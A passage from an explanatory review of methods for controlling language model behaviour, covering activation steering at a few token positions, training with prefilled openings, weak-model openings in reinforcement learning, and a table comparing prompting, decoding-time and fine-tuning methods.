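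Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were responding safely to harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text. The researchers measured how often the model showed the wanted behaviour (control) and how accurately it answered test questions (ability). For each method, they chose the strength that gave the most control on 50 separate examples while keeping at least 80% of the original ability.

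Steering one or five positions often kept much of the control that steering every token gives, and reduced ability less. Steering five positions generally gave more control than steering one, with some loss of ability, and steering every token sometimes gave the most control. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to counteract that tendency.

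The format results show that a brief intervention can affect text written after a long stretch of reasoning. It is unclear whether the effect persists through the changed activations or through the words the model writes because of them. In one example, the steered model starts with "Sorry" and continues with a refusal after the steering has stopped. Prefilling the same word in an unsteered model might have worked as well, but the experiments did not test prefilling. The safety test used only harmful requests, so it did not directly measure unnecessary refusals.

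### Using openings during training

A user who can train the model may still find it useful to include openings in the training. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) questioned the usual practice of deleting phrases such as "Certainly! Here's a revised" from training data. They fine-tuned three small reasoning models on about 600 to 1,000 examples per subject, adding a short prefix to none, a quarter, half or all of the examples.

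The effects were mixed. With a prefix on every example, the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.3%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 55.0% to 51.7%. Safety on two sets of adversarial requests improved in the two larger models. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell in all three models, from 56.5% to 47.5% in the largest. Accuracy on the open-ended version fell in two models and rose from 20.0% to 23.5% in the third, although the paper describes the loss as consistent.

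The maths and factual accuracy test sets had only 200 or 300 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be noise. It is also uncertain why the phrases have a strong influence. Tomar and colleagues argue that it is because they start the response and are hard to predict, but their formal description places the phrases before the question.

In reinforcement learning, a prefilled opening can make a model practise recovering from an unfamiliar start. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. For about 20% of the prompts, Qwen had to finish a solution that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, had begun. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks.

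| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| With Gemma's openings | 39.0% | 70.7% |

Ordinary training made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve, and openings borrowed from other models restored some of that range. Most of Gemma's openings were unhelpful or misleading, yet they helped more than better openings from Qwen models, apparently because the Qwen openings were too similar to what the model would have written itself. Prefilling at the time of use, by contrast, needs an opening that leads the unchanged base model towards a good answer. Shen and colleagues tested only maths and found that the improvement depended on the settings. For example, the gain over 128 attempts almost disappeared when half the prompts had borrowed openings.

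### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how much access the user has to the model. Pan and colleagues note that methods that change the input work with both open and closed models, while those that act during generation often need access to the model's internals. The choice also depends on how many responses the model will generate, because training is a one-off cost, while a helper model adds a cost to every response. If fine-tuning cost $500 and a helper added a tenth of a cent per response, training would be cheaper beyond 500,000 responses.

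| Method | Access to the base model | Length of response | Number of uses | Behaviour it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt or URIAL | Text only | Any length, but weaker in later turns | Any | Chat style and simple formats |
| Fixed opening | Must continue a partial response | Short, or long if the first words settle the approach | Many, because the search takes thousands of responses | Output language, worked solutions |
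| Opening from a small model | Must continue a partial response | Mostly short | Few to moderate | Tasks the small model starts well and the base model finishes better |
| Nudging | Next-token probabilities | Long | Few to moderate | Lists and step-by-step answers |
| Proxy tuning | Scores for every token | Long | Few, because three models run at every step | Style, safety and formats needed throughout |
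| Prefix Steering | Weights and activations | Short or long | Many, because the direction is reusable | Safety, or a format the model resists |
| Fine-tuning | Weights that the user can change | Any length and several turns | Many | New skills, dependable refusals and knowing when to stop |
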